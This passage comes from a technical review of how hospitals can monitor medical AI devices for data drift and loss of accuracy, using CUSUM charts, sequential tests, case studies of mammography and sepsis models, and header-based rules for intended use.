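| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast, with fewer false alarms. With a head start, both sums begin at h/2 instead of 0, which suits a monitor that staff restart after a repair, when the fault may still be there. The chapter also describes the exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent readings the most weight. With suitable settings, its run lengths are close to those of CUSUM, and it reacts slightly faster to large shifts.

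In a standard approximation with k = 0.5 and b = h + 1.166, the average run length is about e^b − b − 1 without a change and 2(b − 1) after a shift of one standard deviation. With h = 4, these are 169 and 8.3 readings. With h = 5, they are 469 and 10.3, close to the exact values in the table. Raising h by 1 therefore makes false alarms almost three times as rare and adds only two readings of delay.

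A hospital can set the alarm threshold, h, based on how many false alarms it can investigate. If it accepts one about every 1,000 days, it needs h = 5.75 and will take 12 days on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. SAS, a statistics software maker, describes this approach in its manual, along with alternatives based on error probabilities and on costs.

The run lengths assume independent, Gaussian readings with a known mean and standard deviation, and hospital data may not meet these assumptions. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) tested CUSUM on a model that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. They monitored the share of examinations that the model called negative, which can be measured without confirmed diagnoses. The chart detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in an average of five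 days, with 293 days between false alarms. The researchers also found that a chart tuned to fairly small shifts can tolerate readings that are not Gaussian.

### An FDA test on CT slices and chest X-rays

Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) tested the three-sigma chart as an input gate and both charts as stream monitors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, the published version of the FDA preprint cited earlier. They trained a network to turn images into features, averaged the features of the normal training images, and measured each training image's similarity to that average. The mean and standard deviation of these similarities set the limits, and the gate flags any new image whose similarity falls outside them.

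For CT, the network had to accept axial (horizontal) slices and flag slices in the two vertical planes. It learned from labelled examples of both right and wrong planes. The slices came from scans of liver tumours and were shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. For X-rays, the network learned only to tell healthy from abnormal images, using 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so it had no examples of unusual inputs. The last column of the table assumes that 1 image in 100 is unusual.

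| Normal images | Unusual images | Unusual images flagged | Normal images flagged | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axial CT slices | CT slices in other planes | 98.0% | 15.2% | 15.4 |
| NIH chest X-rays | CT, MRI, ultrasound, bone X-rays | 98.4% | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| Adults' chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 14.9% | 17.3 |
| NIH chest X-rays | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 85.2% | 17.4% | Not applicable |

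The 15.2% for CT comes from the paper's text. The paper's tables imply 11.6%, but 15.2% fits better with the reported accuracy of 91.3%. For children's X-rays, the published figures are worse than the preprint's 89% and 11%.

Three-sigma limits give a false-alarm rate of 0.27% if the scores are Gaussian and, by Chebyshev's inequality, at most one-ninth, or 11.1%, for any distribution. All four false-alarm rates are above 0.27%, and all but the 0.9% are above 11.1%. In those three cases, the scores for the new axial slices must have had a different mean or a wider spread than the scores for the training slices used to set the limits. A likely reason is that a network's features form tighter groups for the images it was trained on than for new ones. Setting the limits on normal images that the network has never seen avoids this problem.

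The results also differ between the two tests that used adult X-rays as the normal images. The gate flagged 0.9% of the normal images in one test and 14.9% in the other. If both tests had used the same limits and the same adult images, these rates would match regardless of the unusual images, so the limits or the adult images must have differed.

The result for children may have little to do with age. The children's X-rays came from another collection, and the gate flagged 85.4% of them, close to the 85.2% it flagged from the Spanish hospital. Zamzmi and colleagues warn against concluding that age caused the alarm, since the hospital or the way it takes images could also be responsible.

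### Simulated streams of 100 images a day

The team then simulated a hospital that receives 100 images a day for 60 days. At most 1% of the images in the CT and X-ray streams were unusual for the first 30 days, and the share rose on day 31. Both charts used the daily average of the similarity scores.

| Stream | Unusual images from day 31 | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices in other planes | 3–5% | Alarm on day 34, then mostly just inside the limit | Alarm two days after the change |
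| Images other than chest X-rays | 2–4% | Many days near the limit | Alarm on day 31 |
| Children's chest X-rays | 3–5% | Not reported | Alarm within a day, after earlier false alarms |

The abstract of the preprint gives 3–5% for the X-ray stream, but the main text of both versions gives 2–4%.

CUSUM's advantage is expected from the run lengths for a small, lasting shift, but its size is less certain because it depends on how the team set the three-sigma chart's limits. According to the paper, those limits came from the mean and standard deviation of normal images. If these were the limits for single images, they were ten times too wide for an average of 100 images, and narrower limits would have made the simpler chart much more sensitive.

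In the preprint, Zamzmi and colleagues also varied k from 0.10 to 0.75. As k rose, the delay grew from two days to four for CT and from one day to two for X-rays, with no false alarms at any setting. For X-rays at k = 0.5, the preprint's table gives a delay of two days, its text gives one day, and the published paper gives none. The whole-number delays suggest that the team ran each setting only once. If so, differences of a day could be due to chance.

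A month without false alarms is also weak evidence that a monitor rarely raises them. Even one that raises false alarms on 9.5% of days has a 5% chance of raising none in 30 days. The stream with children's X-rays did have false alarms before the change. The team suggest that older children's X-rays look much like adults', which would help explain why some children's images were missed, but hardly explains alarms on days with few or no children's images. The high share of adults' images that were flagged is a more likely cause.

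### Why most flags can be false

The last column of the table of gate results follows from a short formula. If p is the share of images that are unusual, then

false flags per true flag = (1 − specificity)(1 − p) / (sensitivity × p)

The CT gate has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.848. If 1 slice in 100 is in the wrong plane, the gate raises about 15 false flags for each true one, so only 6% of its flags are right. To get down to one false flag for each true one, it could flag no more than 1% of the correct slices.

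When unusual images are rare, specificity matters more than sensitivity. Zamzmi and colleagues compared their method with Deep SVDD, which flags images far from a central point. On the CT slices, Deep SVDD had lower sensitivity (0.872) but higher specificity (0.924) than their method. If 1 slice in 100 were in the wrong plane, Deep SVDD would raise about nine false flags for each true one. The team highlight their own method's better sensitivity, but staff who have to check every flag might prefer Deep SVDD.

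False flags can also hide a change over time. Suppose a hospital tracks only how many of its 100 daily slices the CT gate flags. If the share of wrong slices rises from 0.5% to 4%, the expected count rises only from 15.6 to 18.5, while the daily count has a standard deviation of about 3.6. CUSUM with h = 5 would take more than ten days on average to detect this shift of 0.8 standard deviations. Averaging the similarity scores, as the team did, preserves more information because an extreme slice counts for more than a borderline one.

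### Many signals, tested every day

A monitor that watches many signals has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it runs 14 independent tests a day, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on a normal day is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51

or about 15 days a month. If the signals tend to move together, the chance is lower.

The Bonferroni correction lowers the chance of at least one false alarm to about 4.9% a day. It accounts for the number of signals but not the number of days, so the chance over 30 normal days is still 78%.

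*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026), a small preprint, counted false alarms in a simulation with 14 columns of census data. It used no medical data, and each result averages only five repetitions. The table shows how many of 30 days had a false alarm when nothing had changed.

| Monitor | 50 cases a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
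| Classifier that tells new data from reference data | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, corrected | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The population stability index, common in credit scoring, sorts values into bins and compares each bin's share of the recent data (r) with its share of the reference data (s):

PSI = Σᵢ (rᵢ − sᵢ) ln(rᵢ / sᵢ)

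Singh used ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. With 50 cases a day, chance alone gives each column an average index of about 9/50, or 0.18, so at least one of 14 columns will almost always pass 0.2. A hospital that applied this threshold to 100 patients a day could expect an alarm nearly every day. A fixed threshold therefore needs a minimum number of cases.

Singh writes that correcting for the number of tests substantially reduced false alarms, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov results in the tables are identical with and without the correction at every batch size. The uncorrected tests produced only 0.2 to 0.4 alarm days, when 14 independent tests at the 5% level should produce about 15. The software may have applied a correction in both cases. The preprint also gives 0.05/14 as about 0.007, when it is about 0.0036. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov results are therefore poor evidence about the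 effect of correction, though the correction itself is mathematically sound.

A monitor may also raise few false alarms because it detects very little. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests and maximum mean discrepancy with a standard kernel both raised few false alarms. When Singh shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests raised an alarm on as many as 90% of the affected days. Maximum mean discrepancy missed almost every shift.

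### Tests that allow continuous checking

Ordinary statistical tests assume that somebody decides in advance when to look at the data. If a hospital adds each week's images to a growing collection and repeats a test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests, and it keeps rising towards 100% as testing continues.

A sequential test limits the risk of a false alarm however often staff check the results. Suppose a device normally marks 10% of X-rays as pneumonia, and a hospital wants to know whether the share has risen to 20%. The software starts with a value of 1. It multiplies the value by 0.2/0.1, or 2, for each marked image and by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, for each unmarked image. If the share is still 10%, the expected value stays at 1, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) = 1. The value then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20,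 by a result called Ville's inequality. The hospital can therefore check after every image and raise an alarm at 20. If the share were 20% from the start, the alarm would typically take about 70 images.

The guarantee makes the sequential test slow to detect a change that comes late. While the share is 10%, the test's value usually shrinks, and after 1,000 normal images it is typically around e^−37. If the share then doubles, the test needs about 900 more images to reach 20. CUSUM avoids this delay because its sums never fall below 0, but it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. A hospital could restart the sequential test every month, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

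Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that monitoring should use methods with explicit guarantees about error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release, and describe current monitoring as often manual and sporadic. They propose one test for whether the data have changed and another for whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin.

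For many monitors running at once, they suggest methods that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. One of these, e-BH, can use the values from the sequential test above. With 14 monitors and a limit of 5%, a monitor needs a value of 280 to raise an alarm by itself, but if two monitors reach 140, both raise alarms. e-BH remains valid when the signals are related. Another method, SAFFRON, handles tests that arrive one after another and adjusts each threshold based on earlier results.

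Such guarantees hold only if the test's assumptions are true. The tests that Dolin and colleagues describe assume that cases within each period are independent, but hospitals often take several images of the same patient. If every patient contributed two nearly identical images and the software counted them as independent, a test at the nominal 5% level would raise false alarms about 17% of the time. Dolin and colleagues also acknowledge that tests on complex data may need large samples. Still, a hospital can check the assumptions behind an explicit guarantee, which is difficult with a threshold chosen by eye.

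### Trying out a monitor before use

Testers can measure how quickly a monitor detects a known fault by adding the fault to a copy of the data. For example, they might replace 3% of one day's chest X-rays with knee images and count the days until the alarm. They should repeat this many times with different images and starting days, because the result of a single run may be due to chance. They should also vary the size of the fault, since a monitor that detects a sudden change to 50% knee images may miss a slow rise to 2%. However, this method can test only the faults that testers think of.

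Replaying past data can test the monitor on real changes instead of simulated ones. The monitor processes old images in date order, as Merkow and colleagues did with the start of the pandemic, and testers compare its alarms with service records of new scanners and software updates. A replay also covers a long period quickly, which helps because testers need about 300 independent normal days without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur on no more than 1% of days. After 60 such days, they can rule out only rates above 4.9%. If they adjust the threshold h after seeing the alarms, they need to test the new setting on a separate period, because they chose it to fit the old one.

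Archives may lack images that the live system receives, such as those that staff deleted after noticing a mistake. Silent running fills this gap by having the monitor process live data for some weeks while only the testers see its alarms. They can check whether patients' ages and scanner names arrive correctly, and measure how long it takes to investigate an alarm. Real faults may be too rare during silent running for testers to estimate how many the monitor misses, so they also need the tests with added faults.

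### Why a threshold fails at another hospital

A limit set on one collection of images can work badly on another, as the X-rays from Spain show. Zamzmi and colleagues' method flagged 85% of them, although they were chest X-rays, the kind of image the gate was meant to accept. Zamzmi and colleagues present this result as evidence that their method detects subtle differences between collections, but a device that refused every flagged image would give an answer for only about 15% of the images at that hospital.

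Local reference data can solve much of this problem. In their preprint, Zamzmi and colleagues also trained the feature network on the Spanish images and tested it on the same images that were not chest X-rays. It flagged 98.2% of those images and 3.4% of the normal ones. But this required retraining the network as well as setting new limits, which few hospitals could do without the maker's help.

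Limits can also fail to transfer between hospitals with identical scanners and patients. If one hospital takes 100 X-rays a day and the other takes 25, the daily average varies twice as much at the smaller hospital. Limits set three standard deviations from the mean at the larger hospital would be only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean at the smaller one, where the chart would raise a false alarm on 13% of days. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common unusual images are. In the X-ray test, the gate raised about one false flag for each true one. At a hospital that routes its images so that only 1 in 1,000 is unusual, it would raise nine false flags for each true one.

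The smaller hospital could take one reading for every 100 images instead of one a day. This would restore the original limits, but each reading would take four days to collect. CUSUM with h = 5 would then take about six weeks on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with ten days at the larger hospital.

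## Does an input alarm mean that the device has become less accurate?

An input alarm shows only that the data have changed. Accuracy may stay the same if the device doesn't use whatever changed, and it may fall even when the data look unchanged. The table gives a medical example of each combination.

| | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs change | Chest X-rays in Ontario when Covid-19 arrived | Mammograms in Scotland after a software upgrade |
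| Inputs stay the same | A sepsis model in Massachusetts in spring and summer 2024 | A blood-pressure warning after the hospital changes how it treats patients |

The Massachusetts case shows a model working normally. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, calculated the model's AUROC every week and detected no drift. They did not test the inputs for change, so placing this case in the bottom row is an assumption. The blood-pressure case is a hypothetical from Feng and colleagues.

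### When the same findings mean something else

Accuracy depends on how inputs x and diagnoses y occur together, which has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The first part, P(x), is how often each kind of input occurs. The second, P(y | x), is how likely the disease is given that input. An input monitor uses only x, and monitoring the device's scores adds no information because the device computes them from x. If only P(y | x) changes, every statistic based on inputs or scores keeps its old distribution. The monitor then raises alarms only at its usual false-alarm rate, and a better detector or a larger sample does not help it detect the change.

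Suppose a device warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to drop dangerously, and that it flags 1,000 patients whose pressure is drifting down while their heart rate rises. Under the old guidelines, 300 of them have a dangerous drop. Under new guidelines, nurses give fluids as soon as they see this pattern, and only 100 patients have one. The readings at the time of the warning are the same, but the positive predictive value has fallen from 30% to 10%.

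Changing the definition of a disease has a similar effect. Dutta and colleagues tested one set of predictions, from 198,494 hospital visits, against three accepted definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The inputs were also the same each time, but the AUROC was 0.94 for the definition that US hospitals use in quality reporting, 0.89 for the one common in research and 0.85 for the one designed for public health surveillance.

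Detecting such a change requires outcomes. Feng and colleagues describe methods that refit a model to recent outcomes and compare it with the original. For a complex network, a hospital can refit a simple formula that converts the device's probability s into the observed risk:

log[P(y) / (1 − P(y))] = a + b × log[s / (1 − s)]

If the probabilities are right, a is 0 and b is 1. In the blood-pressure example, patients with a stated risk of 30% now have an actual risk of 10%, so a is −1.35 if b is still 1. A change in the images can also shift the formula, so staff still have to look for the cause.

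### Chest X-rays during the first wave of Covid-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tracked both inputs and accuracy. They used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken from 2016 to 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A research model scored each image for 14 findings, and the monitor combined those scores with features from an autoencoder. It then used a maximum mean discrepancy test to compare 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods.

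The monitor raised an alarm after Covid-19 arrived and again at the end of the first wave, both times with a delay. The model's average AUROC barely changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether the data have changed. It matters more to a hospital that a change in the data is also a poor guide to accuracy. The alarms correctly signalled a change in the patients, but they did not mean that the model had become worse at ranking images for its 14 findings.

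The stable average offers limited reassurance because none of the 14 findings was Covid-19 itself. Averaging can also hide opposite changes, like those Merkow and colleagues saw in Boston. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, the overall accuracy measures shifted by less than 3%, but results for individual findings varied more.

Kore and colleagues also added patients of one kind to samples of 4,000 images. The combined monitor detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but it took an extra 30% of inpatients, or of patients over 65, to trigger an alarm. An extra 40% of men was detectable with 4,000 images but not with 500. The Covid-19 monitor used batches of 500, so it could probably detect only large changes.

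Even an alarm without any accuracy loss can be useful, because it may show that an accuracy check no longer represents the patients. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital where 90% of patients are men, which checks 90 men and 10 women each month. The device is wrong for 7 of the men and 2 of the women, an error rate of 9%. If the population changes to 90% women and the hospital keeps checking 90 men and 10 women, it will still measure 9%, but the true rate will be about 19%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which do not follow from its own counts.)

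### Alarms about changes that the device ignores

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed changes that could not possibly affect a model's answers. The last layer of a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Take a model with two features and one output:

z = 2h₁ − h₂

Adding 1 to the first feature and 2 to the second leaves z unchanged. The chest X-ray models in the experiment had 1,024 features and 18 outputs, and the features could move in 1,013 independent directions without changing any output.

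The team shifted the features of 2,000 images in a direction that left every answer unchanged, at three strengths for each of two models. A monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. The feature monitor worked correctly, since the features had changed. But a hospital that withdrew the device after such an alarm would have lost a tool that was as accurate as before.

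They then altered the images themselves in ten ways, including blurring them, adding noise, rotating them and changing their brightness. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised one or two alarms in 30 tests per model.

To test which signal best predicted harm, Badea and colleagues measured harm as the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). The shift in the average probability predicted this rise with a typical error of 0.007. Always guessing the average rise gave an error of 0.015, and the feature monitors did no better. For the loss of AUROC, however, a feature monitor had the lowest error, and the shift in the average probability was worse than guessing. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of accuracy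 it cares about before choosing a signal.

The changes were simulated, and both models were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The team kept them despite its own minimum of 0.75. Two somewhat better models gave the same result for the harmless shifts. Neither monitor can replace the other, however. With the better models, the feature monitor missed all six changes that deliberately altered the outputs, while the output monitor caught the four larger ones.

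A manufacturer can find out before release which input changes are likely to reduce accuracy. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulates how test images would look if they came from another scanner or another group of patients, then measures the model's accuracy on the simulated images. On chest X-rays, the simulated and real changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best older method. The rank correlation was only 0.49, so the simulation is better at separating large losses from small ones than at ordering similar ones. Scanner changes affected accuracy more than changes in patient demographics, which suggests that scanner alarms need a quicker response than demographic ones.

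### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

The device in the Scottish case was Mia, a European-certified program from Kheiron Medical Technologies. Mia gives each woman's mammograms a score from 0 to 1 and advises recalling her for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. The test used archived images from 55,916 screening visits in the Grampian region between April 2016 and March 2019, so Mia's advice affected no patients.

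Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at the threshold of 0.1117 from its maker, Kheiron, whereas the screening service, in which two people read each case, recalled 5.0%. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several makes of mammography machine, including an older model of the machines used in Grampian, but had never evaluated it on the model Grampian was using.

Raising the local threshold to 0.2938 lowered the recall rate but revealed a second problem. The rate jumped on each of four machines, on different dates. Metadata in the image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate was 8–13% with the old machine software and 24–39% with the new. The human readers did not become less accurate, as the first reader's sensitivity and specificity both rose slightly.

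The upgrade therefore roughly tripled the recall rate, but it was not the only reason the rate was nearly half over the whole three years at the maker's threshold. Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 and 0.4319. The table shows the results for the 45,444 visits that Kheiron had not used to set these thresholds. Sensitivity here counts only cancers found at screening.

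| | Recalled | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, maker's threshold | 48.3% | 98.3% | 52.1% |
| Mia, one threshold per version | 13.0% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 86.1% | 95.2% |

Recalibration removed most of the excess recalls but left the recall rate above 9%, the upper limit for the UK programme. It also reduced the number of cancers Mia would have flagged from 298 to 277, out of 303. The AUROC of 0.95 did not reveal the problem because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

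The software version in the image header would have given the earliest warning, because it changed with the first image after each upgrade. The share of women flagged on each machine would have given the next. Suppose a machine screens 35 women a day and the share flagged rises from 10% to 30%. A three-sigma chart would raise an alarm on any day with nine or more flagged women, which would happen on about three days in four, so staff would probably know within two days. Tracking missed cancers would have given no warning, because the upgrade made Mia flag more women.

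Setting the new thresholds took much longer than detecting the problem would have. Kheiron used images from 200 women with confirmed cancer, and later added images from 35 more, taken after an upgrade. At 8 cancers per 1,000 visits, a service of this size needs about 16 months to find 200 cancers.

The problem affects more than one product. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system ran on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service, without influencing care. The system worked technically, but its threshold needed recalibration because of a distribution shift. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points out that most studies test one program at one site, with one machine from one maker. Such studies can't show whether a threshold will suit other equipment.

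### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Counting alerts is the simplest form of output monitoring. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program within hospital record software that warns of possible sepsis. They counted its alerts before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case, allowing at most one per patient per day.

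| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share rose partly because there were fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would still have risen to 14%. But the number of alerts rose by 43%, so staff had more alerts to deal with as well as sicker patients. A monitor should therefore track both the number of alerts and the share.

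Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the additional alerts may have been correct. They note that even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 because nurses complained about how many there were. A daily count would also have shown managers how large the increase was.

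Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system trains on its own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. It also reports a low positive predictive value, many alerts and large differences between institutions, so an alert volume that is normal at one hospital may be abnormal at another.

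### Estimating accuracy from the device's own confidence

If a device's probabilities are correct, we can use them to estimate its accuracy without any diagnoses. Among 100 X-rays with a probability of 0.7, about 70 should show disease. Suppose a device flags 100 of 1,000 X-rays, with an average probability of 0.7, and the other 900 have an average of 0.02. The expected number of X-rays showing disease is 70 among those flagged and 18 among the rest. The estimated positive predictive value is therefore 70%, and the estimated sensitivity is 70/88, or about 80%.

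Another version needs the probabilities only to put cases in a sensible order. The software sets a confidence cut-off using reference cases with known diagnoses, so that the share of these cases below the cut-off equals the device's error rate on them. If the device is wrong on 8% of reference cases, 8% of them fall below the cut-off. If 15% of recent cases fall below the same cut-off, the estimated error rate for recent cases is 15%.

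Both estimates assume that the link between confidence and error has not changed, but a change in that link is often the problem. Suppose a scanner upgrade inflates the scores, so that the device flags 300 of the 1,000 X-rays. The flagged X-rays still have an average probability of 0.7, and the other 700 still average 0.02. The estimated positive predictive value stays at 70% and the estimated sensitivity rises to 94%, so a hospital relying on these estimates would conclude that the device had improved. If the number of diseased patients is still 88, the true positive predictive value is at most 29%.

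A developer can also train a second model to predict the device's errors. Badea and colleagues tried this, but their error models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images. They rightly attribute this to their own error models rather than to the approach. They also cite newer methods that estimate a full table of hits and false alarms for chest X-rays, and note that all such methods fail when a shift changes the errors without changing the signal used to estimate them.

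### A second opinion from five other models

Independent models can check a device without relying on its own confidence. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five networks on 18,370 public CT scans to detect bleeding in the brain. The networks run alongside a commercial device and need only its final answer. A hospital could therefore monitor a device whose internal workings it can't see, although someone has to supply labelled scans to train the networks.

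The monitor counts how many of the five networks agree with the device. If all five agree, the radiologist can have more confidence in the answer. If the device reports a haemorrhage and two or fewer networks agree, the monitor flags the scan for closer review. If the device reports no haemorrhage, the monitor flags the scan only when all five disagree. Fang and colleagues chose these limits with advice from radiologists, after looking at the device's accuracy at each level of agreement.

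The study tested the monitor with an FDA-cleared device on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed a haemorrhage. The published counts imply that the device found 783 of 1,315 haemorrhages (60%) and correctly classed 96% of the other scans as negative. The table uses the paper's counts and rates to estimate the results for 1,000 scans.

| Scans with a haemorrhage | Device's answer | Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
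|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Haemorrhage | 36 | 11 | 1 |
| 50 | No haemorrhage | 20 | 4 | 14 |
| 150 | Haemorrhage | 32 | 10 | 5 |
| 150 | No haemorrhage | 61 | 11 | 13 |
| 300 | Haemorrhage | 26 | 8 | 9 |
| 300 | No haemorrhage | 121 | 23 | 11 |

With 50 haemorrhages per 1,000 scans, the monitor flags about 30 of the 1,000, and half of those flags are false. The false flags amount to about 1.5% of all scans. The monitor works well for false haemorrhage reports, with about eleven true flags for each false one (rounded to whole scans). It is much weaker for missed haemorrhages, the more dangerous error, because it flags only 4 of 20 and adds 14 false alarms. Fang and colleagues found that when the device reported no haemorrhage, the benefit of monitoring clearly outweighed the false alarms only at the highest of the three haemorrhage rates. They estimated the benefits by assuming that the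 radiologist who reviews a flagged scan is always right.

In 138 cases, the device and all five networks gave the same wrong answer. Fang and colleagues describe this as 4% of scans, but it is 23% of the device's 592 errors. Judging from the counts, 117 of the 138 were missed haemorrhages, mostly very faint ones. In those cases the monitor would have given the radiologist reason to be more confident in a wrong answer. Error detection generally improved as the team increased the number of networks from one to five, the most they tried. To reduce the shared mistakes, they suggest training the networks on artificial examples of difficult scans. The maker has not disclosed the device's training data, so the device and the monitor may have learned from the same scans.

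Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over time to detect drift. This would catch a change that affects the device and the networks differently, but if an upgrade caused the same errors in all six, agreement would stay high.

### What later diagnoses leave out

Comparing the device's answers with later diagnoses avoids these assumptions but introduces others. The most obvious problem is delay. In breast screening, some cancers appear between visits, up to three years after the last screening. By then the hospital may have replaced the scanner, and the maker may have updated the device.

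The measured sensitivity can change considerably depending on which diagnoses the hospital waits for. With its recalibrated thresholds, Mia would have flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening in the Scottish data, but only 47 of the 138 that appeared between visits. Its sensitivity for both kinds together was 73% (324 of 441). Some of the later cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram, so not all of the difference is due to device errors.

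Selective follow-up inflates sensitivity in a similar way. Suppose 100 patients have lung cancer and a chest X-ray device flags 80 of them. All 80 have a CT scan that confirms the disease. Of the 20 it missed, only 2 are found to have cancer, through scans done for some other reason. The hospital's records then show 82 cancers, of which the device found 80, so its sensitivity appears to be 98% instead of 80%. To correct this, the hospital has to investigate a random sample of the unflagged patients, which is expensive and, if it involves extra radiation, hard to justify. Cases in which a doctor overruled the device are easier to collect, but they are not a random sample.

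Many hospitals take the diagnosis from the radiologist's report, often with software that reads the text. Kore and colleagues did this for all their images. They warn that a change in the patient population can also affect this software, for example because doctors write differently about obese patients, and that the resulting label errors may hide a real loss in the device's accuracy.

Treating a patient after a correct warning can prevent the event that would have confirmed the warning. Feng and colleagues call this treatment-related censoring. Suppose 100 patients are heading for a dangerous drop in blood pressure. The device flags 80 of them, along with 40 who are not at risk. Doctors treat all 120 flagged patients and prevent 60 of the episodes.

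| | Without treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who have an episode | 80 of 120 | 20 of 120 |
| Unflagged patients who have an episode | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 17% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The device's success makes it appear to have become much worse. If the maker retrained it on these records, it would learn to rate the most dangerous pattern as fairly safe.

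Treatment can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues studied uses information such as laboratory results and medication, some of which exists only because a doctor already suspects an infection. The AUROC for the research definition of sepsis fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first order for a lactate test, a common step in diagnosing sepsis.

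Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently, so no clinician saw its scores and alerts could not affect treatment. This is straightforward before a hospital starts using a model. Once doctors rely on it, the hospital would have to hide some of the warnings to get equally clean data, which could harm patients.

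## How can use on the wrong patient or for the wrong task be detected?

The most direct check compares each case's stored data against the device's label. It needs no confirmed diagnoses and no access to the model, but someone first has to turn the label's wording, which was written for regulators, into conditions that software can test.

### From a label to rules

BriefCase, an Aidoc program, looks for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans and alerts staff to suspected cases so they can read those scans first. Aidoc's *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)* describes the version released in 2022, which is for patients aged 18 or older and for scans without contrast agent, a fluid that makes blood vessels stand out. The indications for use on record at the FDA set the same age limit. HL7, which develops standards for exchanging health data, lists more detailed criteria for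 Aidoc's software in a machine-readable file: a head or neck CT protocol without contrast, a scanner with at least 64 slices, a patient aged 18 or older, and slices 0.625 to 5.0 mm thick. It also excludes technically inadequate scans. The criteria are written as ordinary sentences, so a person still has to translate them for a computer and notice that the file allows neck scans while the FDA's wording covers only the head.

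Medical images use a common format called DICOM, in which each file has a header with fields for the patient, the scanner and the settings. Rules for an adult head-CT triage tool could look like this:

| Rule | Where the software looks | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Birth date and scan date | 18 or over on the day of the scan |
| Type of scan | Modality field | CT |
| Body part | Body-part field and procedure code | Head in both |
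| Contrast | Contrast field and procedure code | Field blank, and code for a scan without contrast |
| Slice thickness | Slice-thickness field | 0.625–5.0 mm |
| Scanner | Model name, checked against a local list | 64 slices or more |
| View | Orientation field | Horizontal slices |
| Reason | Referring doctor's request | Head injury or other sudden symptoms |

A hospital might add the last two rules, which are not among the criteria above, after asking the maker. A CT study often includes the same scan reconstructed in other planes, and an urgent alert is of little use for a planned follow-up scan.

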